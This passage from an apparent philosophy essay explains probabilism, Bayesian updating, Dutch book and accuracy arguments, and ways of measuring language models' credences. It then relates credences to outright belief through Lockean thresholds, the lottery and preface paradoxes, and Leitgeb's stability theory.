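2. *Normalization*: if *A* is a tautology, *cr*(*A*) = 1.
3. *Finite additivity*: if *A* and *B* are incompatible, *cr*(*A* or *B*) = *cr*(*A*) + *cr*(*B*).

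*A* and its negation are incompatible, and "*A* or not *A*" is a tautology, so the credences in *A* and not *A* must add up to 1. It also follows that the warden cannot be more confident that Tweety is a yellow bird than that he is a bird.

The second axiom requires certainty about every tautology, however long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses someone who has no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable for her, but if the sentence is a tautology, the axiom requires 1. Probabilism therefore idealises an agent's grasp of logic, much as AGM theory does by requiring belief sets to be closed under logical consequence.

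### How far evidence should move a credence

Conditionalization tells an agent how to change her credences when she learns *E*. Her new credence in *H* should equal her old credence in *H* given *E*, which Bayes' theorem lets her calculate:

*cr*(*H* | *E*) = *cr*(*E* | *H*) *cr*(*H*) / [*cr*(*E* | *H*) *cr*(*H*) + *cr*(*E* | not *H*) *cr*(not *H*)].

Suppose a farmer describes an animal in his barn to a vet. She has a credence of 0.3 that it is a bat and 0.7 that it is a bird. She thinks a bat would be active after dark with probability 0.8, and a bird with probability 0.2. Then she learns that the animal is active after dark.

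| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bat, active after dark | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Bat, not active after dark | 0.06 | 0 |
| Bird, active after dark | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Bird, not active after dark | 0.56 | 0 |

She sets the two possibilities that conflict with the evidence to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.38, so that they again add up to 1. Her credence that the animal is a bat rises from 0.3 to about 0.63. The ratio between the two remaining possibilities stays the same, because the evidence gives her no reason to favour either. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise her credence to about 0.87. A yes-or-no record might show her suspending judgement through most of this, even though each sign changed what was sensible for her to do.

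Credences also capture a change in the warden's case that the belief set did not. When she confirmed that Tweety was a bird, her outright beliefs stayed the same, but her credence would have risen.

Surprising evidence has a larger effect. In 1919, observers of a solar eclipse found that the Sun deflects starlight, as Einstein's theory of general relativity implied. When a theory implies the evidence, its new credence is its old one divided by the credence in the evidence. A physicist who gave the theory 0.1 and the deflection 0.2 would move to 0.5. One who gave the theory 0.1 but had expected the deflection anyway, with a credence of 0.8, would move only to 0.125. (The figures are invented.)

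All of this depends on the agent's starting credences. With some coherent starting credences, seeing a hundred black ravens can make her less confident that the next one will be black. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians also require starting credences to be free from bias, for instance by having the agent spread her credence evenly over the possibilities unless she has a reason not to. This rule has long been controversial. AGM theory has a similar gap, since it does not specify where an agent's ordering of possibilities should come from.

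It is less clear what conditionalization requires of a language model. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that the rule does not apply to present models, because nobody has explained what counts as evidence for them. Developers can change a model's beliefs by retraining or editing it, but this does not give the model reasons to change them. The prompt seems a better candidate for evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) puts a question and some evidence into one prompt and asks the model to answer using that evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise accept that a model can temporarily update its beliefs on what it reads, and that it may be reasonable to demand some coherence over time within a single run.

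### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for probabilism comes from Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937). Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.5 that it will not. She should consider $0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $0.90 and collect $1.

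A bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone whose betting prices violate the probability axioms. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without the converse, Anna would have no reason to think becoming coherent would help her.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out two assumptions about prices. The first is that an agent with credence *p* ought to pay *pS* for a bet that pays *S*. The second, the Package Principle, is that the price she ought to pay for several bets together is the sum of what she ought to pay for each. Both are open to doubt. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may sensibly refuse a cheap bet on something she is almost sure of, and Anna could decline the second ticket after buying the first.

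She may also never meet a bookmaker, or she may meet an incompetent one who buys both tickets from her for $1.20, giving her a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this symmetry between sure losses and sure gains to build a parallel argument that people ought to *violate* the axioms. He also showed that this argument fails if agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent agents will then also take deals that are sure to make money, so incoherence gives no advantage.

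The argument is more convincing if the lost money is only a symptom. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) points out, someone willing to accept each bet separately would not accept the whole bundle for a guaranteed loss. Anna's two tickets are worth $1 together, but she values them separately at a total of $1.20. She is valuing one thing at two prices, which is a mistake even if she never bets. Understood this way, the argument can apply to a language model, and researchers can use the size of the guaranteed loss to measure how incoherent a model's credences are.

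### Accuracy and the Brier score

James Joyce gave an argument in 1998 that does without bets. If a credence is an estimate of whether a proposition is true, with 1 for truth and 0 for falsehood, it should be as close to the right value as possible. The Brier score, which served earlier as a payment, can also work as a penalty for missing that value: one squares the difference between each credence and the truth value and adds up the results. If it rains, Anna's penalty is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34. If she lowered each credence by 0.1, she would do better in either case:

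| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Joyce proved that for any set of credences that violates the probability axioms, there is a coherent set, meaning one that satisfies them, that is closer to the truth however things turn out. Coherent credences can still be badly wrong, but no alternative is closer to the truth in every case.

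An agent has reason to care about coherence only if its beliefs are supposed to be true. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained are supposed to help it predict text, not to be true. The text it learns from is full of contradictions, so it may well give more than 0.5 both to a proposition and to its negation without failing at its task. They contrast belief with imagination, since it is a mistake to believe falsely that one is the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for the model's states, although they concede that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If they are right, coherence is a fair standard for a chatbot but not for the pre-trained model it was built from.

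### Deriving credences and utilities from preferences

Representation theorems derive an agent's credences and utilities from her preferences. If Anna prefers a bet that pays $1 if it rains to one that pays $1 if the train is late, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. We can measure her credence in rain by comparing the first bet with a lottery of a hundred tickets that she considers equally likely to win. If she is indifferent between $1 if it rains and $1 if one of 70 particular tickets wins, her credence in rain is 0.7. We can then use rain to measure her utilities. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a weekend in Canberra and a gamble that yields the best outcome if it rains and the worst if it does not, the weekend has a utility of 0.7.

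The procedure assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Anna in any weather. If the prize had been an umbrella, she might have picked the bet on rain just because umbrellas are more useful when it rains. The assumption matters because we observe only the choice, which depends on both credences and utilities. The travel assistant's booking, which fitted two opposite interpretations, raised the same problem.

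Leonard Savage's theorem, which Herrmann and Levinstein list with those of Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey, deals with this by using a whole pattern of preferences. Savage treats an action as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. The agent's preferences among actions must satisfy several axioms, including transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Transitivity means that if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she prefers *a* to *c*. Under the sure-thing principle, if two actions have the same outcome when it rains, her preference between them depends only on what happens when it does not. If she satisfies all the axioms, she counts as maximizing expected utility with exactly one credence function. Her utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved a similar result for utilities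 alone, with the probabilities given in advance.

Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other, which left open how an interpreter should separate them. Savage's theorem shows that, for a sufficiently consistent agent, there is only one way to separate them of the kind he describes. But like Grove's result about AGM revision, it shows only that the agent acts *as if* she had the states in question. Behaviourists, who are common in microeconomics, need nothing more. Mentalists hold that credences and utilities are real psychological states that cause behaviour, so they need further evidence that these states exist.

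### An agent that cannot be paid

Bets do not reliably reveal a language model's credences, because the model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that promising to pay the model according to its Brier score fails for the same reasons. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report its credences honestly only if it wants a higher score. A model may instead produce a number typical of texts about forecasters and payments.

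A more basic problem for representation theorems is that it is unclear whether a model has preferences at all. Herrmann and Levinstein added in 2024 that models do no long-term planning, have no bodies and act only through the text they produce. The point about planning is now weaker, as the coding agents described earlier show. But more complex behaviour does not guarantee the consistent preferences that Savage's theorem requires, and changing the prompt can still change a model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model. Researchers can also reset a model to the same state before each question, which is impossible with a person.

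Developers can also reward honesty through training. In *ConfTuner* (2025), a model answers a question and then completes the phrase "Confidence:" with a number from 0 to 100. The researchers compute the probability the model gives to each number and train it to favour the one that best matches whether its answer is correct. Adjusting the weights takes the place of a payment and does not require the model to want anything. But this training changes the model that the researcher set out to measure. It can also succeed without giving access to any belief, because a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

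Another approach is to look for the credences that best predict a model's decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* does this and reports that the probabilities a model states are relatively good measures of these credences, especially in highly capable models.

### Three ways to estimate a model's credence

Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish three common methods in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* and illustrate them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

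A researcher can ask the model for a stated probability, such as "75%". *From Evidence to Belief* uses a prompt that asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct, with no further explanation. This method takes the least work and is the only one that needs neither access to the model's internal numbers nor repeated questioning. The stated probabilities may not be coherent, however. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding by Freedman and Toni that the credences models report violate basic axioms of probability.

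One can also ask "Who directed *Fight Club*?" a hundred times and count the answers. If the model names Fincher 95 times, the estimate is 0.95. If it names him 40 times, Quentin Tarantino 25 times and Sofia Coppola 35 times, the estimate is 0.40.

The third method uses token probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and the model gives the token "True" a probability of 0.45 and "False" a probability of 0.15. The remaining 0.40 belongs to other tokens, such as the first word of a longer reply. To get a credence, the researcher considers only the two answers and divides:

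0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

This step, called normalization, hides how much probability it leaves out. A model that gave "True" 0.0045 and "False" 0.0015 would also get 0.75, although it hardly ever gives either answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore tracks the probability outside the listed meanings separately. It also distinguishes the probability of one token from that of a complete phrase, which is the product of the probabilities of each successive token. If the model gives "David" 0.9 and then "Fincher" 0.8, the full name has a probability of 0.72.

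The user's settings can distort these estimates. The network first gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*).

The user chooses the temperature, *T*. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. In the example, "True" is three times as likely as "False" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it is nine times as likely, and the estimated credence rises from 0.75 to 0.90. At 2 the estimate falls to about 0.63. The model's weights don't change, so it would be strange to say that its beliefs had. Users can also restrict the program to the most likely tokens. A strict limit makes the model give nearly the same answer every time, so it looks certain when its answers are counted.

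Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this by sampling from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities, at the temperature used in training, which is typically 1. With one-token answers, the share of trials that give an answer then approaches that answer's token probability as the number of trials grows. A close match between the two methods therefore doesn't confirm either of them, because both measure the same thing.

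Stated probabilities depend on the settings as well, since the program also picks the number at random. The same question might produce "75%" once and "90%" another time. Keeling and Street compare this with a person whose credence disposes her to report numbers in a certain range. If most of a hundred replies lie between 93 and 97 per cent, 95 per cent is a plausible estimate of the credence. But they find no established mechanism by which a model's credence, if it has one, would show up in its replies.

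### Assent as a measure of belief

Hofweber and colleagues propose to define a model's credences by its token probabilities. Their idea, the *Minimal Assent Connection*, is that the strength of a model's belief in *p* corresponds to how likely it is to say yes when asked whether *p*. The researcher asks "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". Call the sum *as*(*p*), and call the corresponding sum for dissenting replies *ds*(*p*). The credence is then

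*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

They divide because a chatbot may decline to discuss the matter, and a high probability of declining need not reflect doubt about *p*. In practice, researchers can approximate the credence using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The proposal applies to any proposition one can ask about, and it does not assume that the model is rational. Suppose a model's credence in "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is 0.75. Asked whether he did *not* direct it, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.24 and "no" 0.36, so its credence in the negation is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.36) = 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.15, but they would add up to 1 if the model were coherent. Because the definition allows this result, we can use it to discover that a model is incoherent.

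Keeling and Street consider almost exactly this principle and reject it. Their main objection concerns replies such as "probably" and "unsure". These express an attitude to the proposition, so we cannot exclude them as meaningless, as we can "triangle". It is also unclear how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably" in one number.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies so that they can check whether a model's hedges match its credences. That check would be circular if the hedges helped to determine the credences. This is a good reason, but leaving out hedges can produce a misleading credence. If a model replies "probably not" with a probability of 0.90, "yes" with 0.06 and "no" with 0.04, the formula gives it a credence of 0.60, although its usual reply shows that it leans towards "no".

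A model may also give different probabilities of assent to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", so any definition of credence that relies on one wording is arbitrary. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* avoids this by treating each prompt as an imperfect measurement of one underlying belief. This approach seems better, but it requires giving up the claim that the probability of assent *is* the credence.

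Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition captures only "revealed" belief, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie. This is a serious restriction for safety researchers, who most need a read-out in those cases.

### The probability of a word and the probability of an event

Even an honest model's probability of saying "yes" might differ from its credence in *p*. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, develop this objection with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model that continues ordinary text might give "heads" a probability of, say, 0.8, because people write "heads" more often than "tails". A model that has to guess the next toss should always choose heads, giving the word a probability of 1. It would then be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it guessed heads only 60 per cent of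 the time. The number 0.6 is the right output only if the task is to report the probability itself.

They support the point about ordinary text with a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, which found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because people rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. Opinions cause a similar problem. If about 10 per cent of people think that the Earth is flat, a model that reproduces this distribution will confidently say that it is flat in one conversation out of ten, even if the model is quite certain that the Earth is round.

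Part of this criticism doesn't apply to reading out beliefs. Wagner and Abend need the model's own estimate to be accurate because they want probabilities that are correct about the world. A read-out of belief should report the model's estimate even when it is wrong. If a model is confident that most bananas are green, a good read-out should return that mistake. But the word "green" doesn't show whether the model has this belief or has only learned what people bother to write.

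The other part applies directly to Hofweber and colleagues. They attribute beliefs mainly to models that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness, but the training of those models also rewards the best answer. A model with a credence of 0.6 in *p* does best to say "yes" every time, and the formula would then give it a credence of 1. Training rarely pushes the probability of "yes" to 1, because developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its pre-trained state. That probability therefore probably reflects a mixture of how people write, which answer is best and how confident the model is. It may still rise with the model's confidence, in which case it would show which of two propositions the model believes more strongly. But it would be of little use for a decision like the warden's, which depended on the difference between 0.95 and 0.99.

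Wagner and Abend prefer stated probabilities. When asked how likely heads is, a model that aims at accuracy has no reason to exaggerate, because "60 per cent" is the accurate answer. They admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated but cite evidence that credences derived from token probabilities are worse. They think better models can overcome the poor calibration of stated probabilities, whereas the problem with token probabilities is that they are the wrong quantity to use.

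However, a model's stated probabilities do not clearly favour credences over outright beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France, which is a strong belief about Paris, from the belief that there is a 99 per cent chance that it is, which is a belief about a chance. Wagner and Abend themselves describe a speaker's beliefs as a set of propositions, some of which are about probabilities. A model that writes "60 per cent" about a coin landing heads might therefore believe outright that the chance of heads is 60 per cent.

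### Whether models have credences

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is 75 per cent confident, they generally mean it literally and are not using shorthand. If the phrase referred only to token probabilities, it would make sense for claims about which word comes next, but researchers use it for claims about films, logic and much else. Many researchers also hope to train models that are honest about their own uncertainty, which they explicitly distinguish from imitating someone who is well calibrated, so they must think that models have uncertainty to be honest about.

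These researchers' evidence also suggests that they mean credence in the mentalist's sense. They cite the model's reports and the spread of its answers, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. This makes their claims ambitious, because all such claims are false if models have no credences. Even if models do have them, current techniques may give the wrong numbers because of the problems with settings, wording and hedges.

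Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. The most promising argument is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can explore a simulated space through text commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But its grasp of statistical patterns in language might also explain this.

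Probes that detect truth provide some further support, but Keeling and Street point out that the probes would also work if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state need not be a credence, which requires the model to represent a degree of confidence in the proposition. The probes' success is equally compatible with a model that only marks each statement as true or false.

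## Deriving outright beliefs from credences

Many philosophers think that an agent has a single state of confidence, which a credence describes with a number and an outright belief describes more coarsely. In the same way, a weather report can give tomorrow's temperature as 35 degrees or just call the day hot, and anyone who knows the temperature and what counts as hot can tell whether the day is hot. If these philosophers are right, a researcher only has to measure a model's credences, because its belief set follows from them.

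### A threshold for belief

The simplest way to get from credences to beliefs is a belief threshold. Under what the philosopher Richard Foley called the *Lockean thesis*, it is rational to believe a proposition if one's credence in it is high enough. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, define the belief set for a threshold *λ* as

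*B* = {*p* : *cr*(*p*) ≥ *λ*}.

The threshold has to be above 1/2. Otherwise, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in rain would believe both that it will rain and that it will not.

A threshold only just above one half also allows an odd result, in which learning something you already believe reverses another of your beliefs. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.4 that her train will be late and the day dry, 0.2 that it will be late and the day wet, and 0.4 that it will be on time and the day wet. With a threshold of 0.6, she believes that the train will be late and that it will rain. Then she learns that the train is late. Her credence in a dry day rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so she now believes that it will not rain. Goodman and Salow (2023) note in *Belief Revision from Probability* that such reversals are impossible if the threshold is above about 0.62.

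One can also derive a threshold from the decisions an agent faces. The warden can pay $10 for a second examination or risk losing $500 if Tweety is not a bird. She should skip the examination once her credence that he is a bird passes 0.98, and above that threshold she acts as she would if she were certain. Kyburg (1997) generalizes the point in *Probabilistic Acceptance*. If the ratio of costs to benefits in an agent's decisions always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a credence of 0.75 leads to the same choices as certainty. The agent can then treat the proposition as true without calculating expected utilities.

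This explains why an agent with credences would bother with outright beliefs. But if the possible loss rose to $5,000, the warden's threshold would rise to 0.998, and she might stop believing that Tweety is a bird without learning anything about him. By Friedman and Duede's test, an attitude that shifts with the stakes like this is acceptance and not belief, and Kyburg himself calls it acceptance.

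### The lottery and the preface

Any fixed threshold below 1 leads to the lottery paradox, which Kyburg published in 1961. Take a fair lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and a threshold of 0.95. An agent's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so she believes that it will lose, and she believes the same of every other ticket. But she is certain that one ticket will win, so her credence that all 100 tickets will lose is 0. Her beliefs are inconsistent even though her credences obey the probability axioms.

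Her belief set also breaks AGM theory's closure rule for conjunctions much shorter than the full one. Each ticket she adds to a conjunction lowers its probability by 0.01. She believes that each of the first six tickets, taken individually, will lose. She also believes that the first five will all lose, with a credence of exactly 0.95, but she does not believe that all six will, since her credence in that is 0.94.

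Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a larger lottery brings it back. For a threshold of 1 − *ε*, 1/*ε* tickets (rounded up) are enough, so a threshold of 0.999 fails with 1,000 tickets. A threshold of 1 avoids the problem, but then an agent believes only what she is certain of. That seems far too strict, unless everyday talk of belief is loose, as the philosopher Sarah Moss holds.

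David Makinson described the related preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers must contain one. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. Her credence that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and her credence that at least one is false is about 0.951. With a threshold of 0.95, she believes every claim in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false. Kyburg finds the same pattern in science, where we can be sure that each measurement is accurate within three standard deviations and equally sure that a thousand or so will include one that is not.

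The preface paradox is harder to explain away than the lottery paradox. Many people would suspend judgement on whether a particular ticket will lose, but it would be strange to tell an author to suspend judgement on everything in her own book. John Pollock tried to separate the two cases by pointing out that lottery tickets depend on one another, since each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win. However, Kyburg cites work by Goodwin and Neufeld showing that the paradox also arises in many real lotteries whose tickets are independent.

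Other philosophers have added conditions to the threshold to keep beliefs consistent. Keith Lehrer proposed that an agent should accept a highly probable statement only if it is more probable than anything that conflicts with it. Kyburg replied with a lottery in which every ticket has a slightly different chance. The agent can accept that the least likely ticket will lose, then that the next one will, and so on, until she concludes that the last ticket will win, although its chance may be tiny. The agent could instead consider the statements one at a time and skip any that would make her beliefs inconsistent. She would then believe that whichever ticket she considered last will win. A language model's belief set would likewise depend on the order in which the researcher asked the questions.

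Kyburg would rather keep the threshold and give up closure. He points out that the agent never believes a contradiction of the form "*p* and not *p*", because its credence never reaches the threshold. She can also safely draw any conclusion that follows from a single belief, because the conclusion is at least as probable as the belief. When she combines *k* beliefs, each with a credence of at least 1 − *ε*, the conjunction has a credence of at least 1 − *kε*. With a threshold of 0.95, the conjunction of two beliefs has a credence of at least 0.90, and she would need at least 20 beliefs to derive a contradiction. She can therefore reason from a few beliefs at a time as long as she keeps track of how many she has used.

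This matters when researchers test models for coherence. If they ask a model about all 100 tickets and record every confident "yes, it will lose" as an outright belief, they will find an inconsistent belief set. But the model's credences might be coherent, in which case the inconsistency would come from how the researchers turned them into beliefs.

### When a threshold respects logic

Some thresholds do produce closed belief sets. To see when, we can give the vet from the earlier example credences in the four possibilities about Tweety instead of ranks:

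| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird, and birds here fly | 0.60 |
| Tweety is a bird, but not all birds here fly | 0.25 |
| Tweety is not a bird, and birds here fly | 0.10 |
| Tweety is not a bird, and not all birds here fly | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.7, she believes that Tweety is a bird (0.85) and that birds here fly (0.70), but not that both are true (0.60), so her belief set is not closed. With a threshold of 0.8, she suspends judgement on whether birds here fly and believes only that Tweety is a bird and what follows from it, so the set is closed.

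Flaminio and colleagues proved exactly when this is possible, assuming that there are finitely many worlds and that each has a probability above zero. Some threshold between 1/2 and 1 yields a closed set that contains more than logical truths if and only if the probabilities have a *step*. A step occurs where a world is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined, and there is at least one less probable world. The vet's credences have three steps, because 0.60 is more than 0.40, 0.25 is more than 0.15, and 0.10 is more than 0.05. These give closed belief sets at thresholds of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95.

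A closed belief set has a strongest belief, the conjunction of everything in it. Suppose this belief leaves open a world that is no more probable than all the worlds it rules out combined. Then the proposition that this world is not actual is at least as probable as the strongest belief, so the agent must believe it too. But that contradicts the assumption that her beliefs leave the world open.

The condition becomes harder to meet as an agent leaves more possibilities open. If her strongest belief leaves *n* worlds open, her credence in it must be greater than *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 for two worlds and 0.99 for 99 worlds. A fair lottery has no step, since every ticket is equally likely to win, so no threshold below 1 can give the agent a closed belief set that goes beyond what she is certain of.

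Revision can also destroy closure. Flaminio and colleagues propose that when an agent learns something she did not yet believe, she should raise her credence in it just to the threshold, keeping the relative probabilities the same among the worlds where it is true and among those where it is false. Suppose the vet, with a threshold of 0.8, learns that not all birds here fly. Her credence in this rises from 0.30 to 0.80, and her credence that Tweety is a bird falls from 0.85 to about 0.84. She now believes both propositions but not their conjunction, in which her credence is only about 0.67, so her belief set is no longer closed.

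An advantage of this method over conditionalization is that it never raises a credence to 1, so the vet can later learn that birds here do fly after all. But although the method always satisfies AGM theory's postulates of success, inclusion and extensionality, it can violate closure, vacuity and consistency.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb's theory starts from a different idea, which he calls the *Humean thesis*. A belief should have a high and stable credence, meaning one that stays high when the agent supposes other things that her beliefs do not rule out. The lecture *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* derives the theory in two ways, each combining one half of the Lockean thesis with a logic of belief.

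To find out whether a set of worlds *S* is stable, we look for the supposition that would lower its credence most. This is the supposition that the actual world is either the least probable member of *S*, *w*, or somewhere outside *S*. Given that supposition, the credence in *S* is

*cr*(*w*) / [*cr*(*w*) + *cr*(not *S*)].

It stays above a threshold *r* if and only if

*cr*(*w*) > [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × *cr*(not *S*).

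When *r* is one half, the fraction in brackets equals 1, so a set is stable when each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside the set combined.

In the vet's case, the first possibility alone is stable, because 0.60 is more than 0.40. The first two together are stable because the less probable of them, at 0.25, is more than the remaining 0.15. The first three are also stable, because the least probable of them, at 0.10, is more than the remaining 0.05. The set of the first and third possibilities is not stable, because 0.10 is less than the 0.30 outside it. The set of all four is always stable, but it doesn't rule out any of the possibilities.

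These are the same sets that the steps picked out. A higher *r* makes stability stricter. If *r* is 0.75, each world in the set must be more than three times as probable as all the worlds outside it combined. None of the vet's three sets passes, so she would have no beliefs about Tweety.

The stable sets fit inside one another, like the spheres in Grove's model of AGM revision. If the vet finds out only that the first possibility is false, her credences in the other three become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and she comes to believe the second. If she then finds out that the second is also false, her credence in the third becomes about 0.67, and she comes to believe the third. Her credences supply the ordering that AGM theory needs but does not explain. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) lists this connection among several arguments for Leitgeb's theory.

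The theory has a permissive version, in which the vet may take any of the stable sets as her strongest belief. She believes that birds here fly if she takes the first possibility alone, but suspends judgement if she takes the first two. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* explains that choosing a stable set amounts to choosing a Lockean threshold, in her case 0.60, 0.85 or 0.95. The stricter version, the *stability rule*, removes this choice by having the agent believe as much as she can while her beliefs remain stable. With *r* at one half, the vet then believes the first possibility.

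### What stability costs

Mierzewski (2018) describes the stability rule as a formal solution to the lottery paradox. The rule avoids inconsistency by withholding belief. In the lottery with 100 tickets, there are 100 worlds, one for each possible winner, each with a probability of 0.01. If a set leaves out even one world, each world inside it is no more probable than the excluded worlds combined. Only the set of all 100 is stable, so the agent does not believe of any ticket that it will lose. The same is true with a million tickets, when her credence that a given ticket will lose is 0.999999. Yet the vet may believe that Tweety is a bird at a credence of 0.85.

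The result for the preface is worse. The author's 300 claims could turn out true or false in many combinations, each 99 times as probable as any combination with one more error. But there are at least 300 combinations with one more error, and together they are more probable than the original combination, unless one more error would make every claim false. With *r* at one half, she can rule out only the combination in which every claim is false. She can therefore believe that at least one of her claims is true, but she can't believe any particular claim.

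One can avoid these results by dividing the possibilities less finely. If the agent only considers whether ticket 7 will win, there are two possibilities, and "it will lose" is stable because 0.99 is more than 0.01. The author can likewise believe each of her claims when she considers it by itself. This approach has some justification because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* points out, context usually determines which details of a possible world we care about. But it makes belief depend on the question. A language model with fixed credences would believe that ticket 7 will lose when a researcher asks about that ticket alone, and suspend judgement when she asks which of the 100 will win.

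Goodman and Salow object that stability rules out too many ordinary beliefs. If someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, it seems reasonable to believe that this will take no more than seven flips, since the probability is 127/128. But the probability that it takes exactly seven is 1/128, and so is the probability that it takes longer, so supposing the first six land tails, the credence that seven will be enough falls to one half. They report that, under their version of the theory, the only informative belief one could have about the number of flips is that there will be just one.

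In Goodman and Salow's own account, the agent ranks the answers to a question by probability and adds up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches the threshold, including any answers tied with the last one. She believes that one of these answers is correct. With a threshold of 0.99, she believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, she believes that it will take at most seven more, so she gives up her belief that seven would be enough in total. The tails did not conflict with anything she believed, so giving up that belief violates AGM's vacuity postulate. They think that she is right and the postulate is wrong.

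Their account also allows an agent to reverse a belief after learning something compatible with it. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 that a deck of cards is normal and 0.1 that it is a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. With a threshold of 0.85, you believe that it is normal. You then draw an ace of spades, which a normal deck also contains. Your credence in the trick deck rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/52), or about 0.852, so you now believe that it is a trick deck.

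Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly avoid more of these conflicts with AGM theory by comparing the answers only with one another. An agent might rule out any answer that is less than a fifth as probable as another. But if the question is which deck you have and which card you will draw, the trick deck has a probability of 0.1, while each card from the normal deck has about 0.017. You would rule out every card from the normal deck and so believe, before drawing, that you have the trick deck, even though your credence in that is only 0.1. Goodman and Salow reject the theory for this reason.

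Kyburg gives up closure, Goodman and Salow give up part of AGM revision, and Leitgeb gives up many beliefs people ordinarily have. A researcher who converts a model's credences into a belief set has to choose among these sacrifices, and her choice will affect which inconsistencies and failures of revision she later finds.

### Whether either form reduces to the other

Some philosophers conclude that credence and outright belief are separate attitudes, neither reducible to the other. The warden's case showed that one cannot recover credences from a belief set. On the permissive version of Leitgeb's theory, the vet's credences are compatible with several belief sets, which suggests that one cannot derive a belief set from credences either. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that Leitgeb's condition relates belief to credence without deriving the whole belief set from a single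 high probability. Leitgeb also leaves open how a mind would implement his theory.

Another argument for treating belief and credence as separate attitudes is that a person may have the same credence in two claims but believe only one of them. Someone can be 99 per cent sure that ticket 7 will lose and 99 per cent sure of a date she has looked up in an archive. She would state the date without hesitation, and if it turned out to be wrong, she would say she had been mistaken. If ticket 7 won, she might say only that something unlikely had happened. If she believes the date but not that the ticket will lose, her credence cannot explain the difference.

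A defender of reduction can reply that the difference comes from the question she is considering. The ticket is one of 100 equal possibilities, whereas the rival dates are probably not on her mind. Credences would then determine beliefs once we add the question and the threshold. I think this is a good reply to the argument from equal credences, but it gives up the simple picture of the weather report, in which the number and the threshold were enough.

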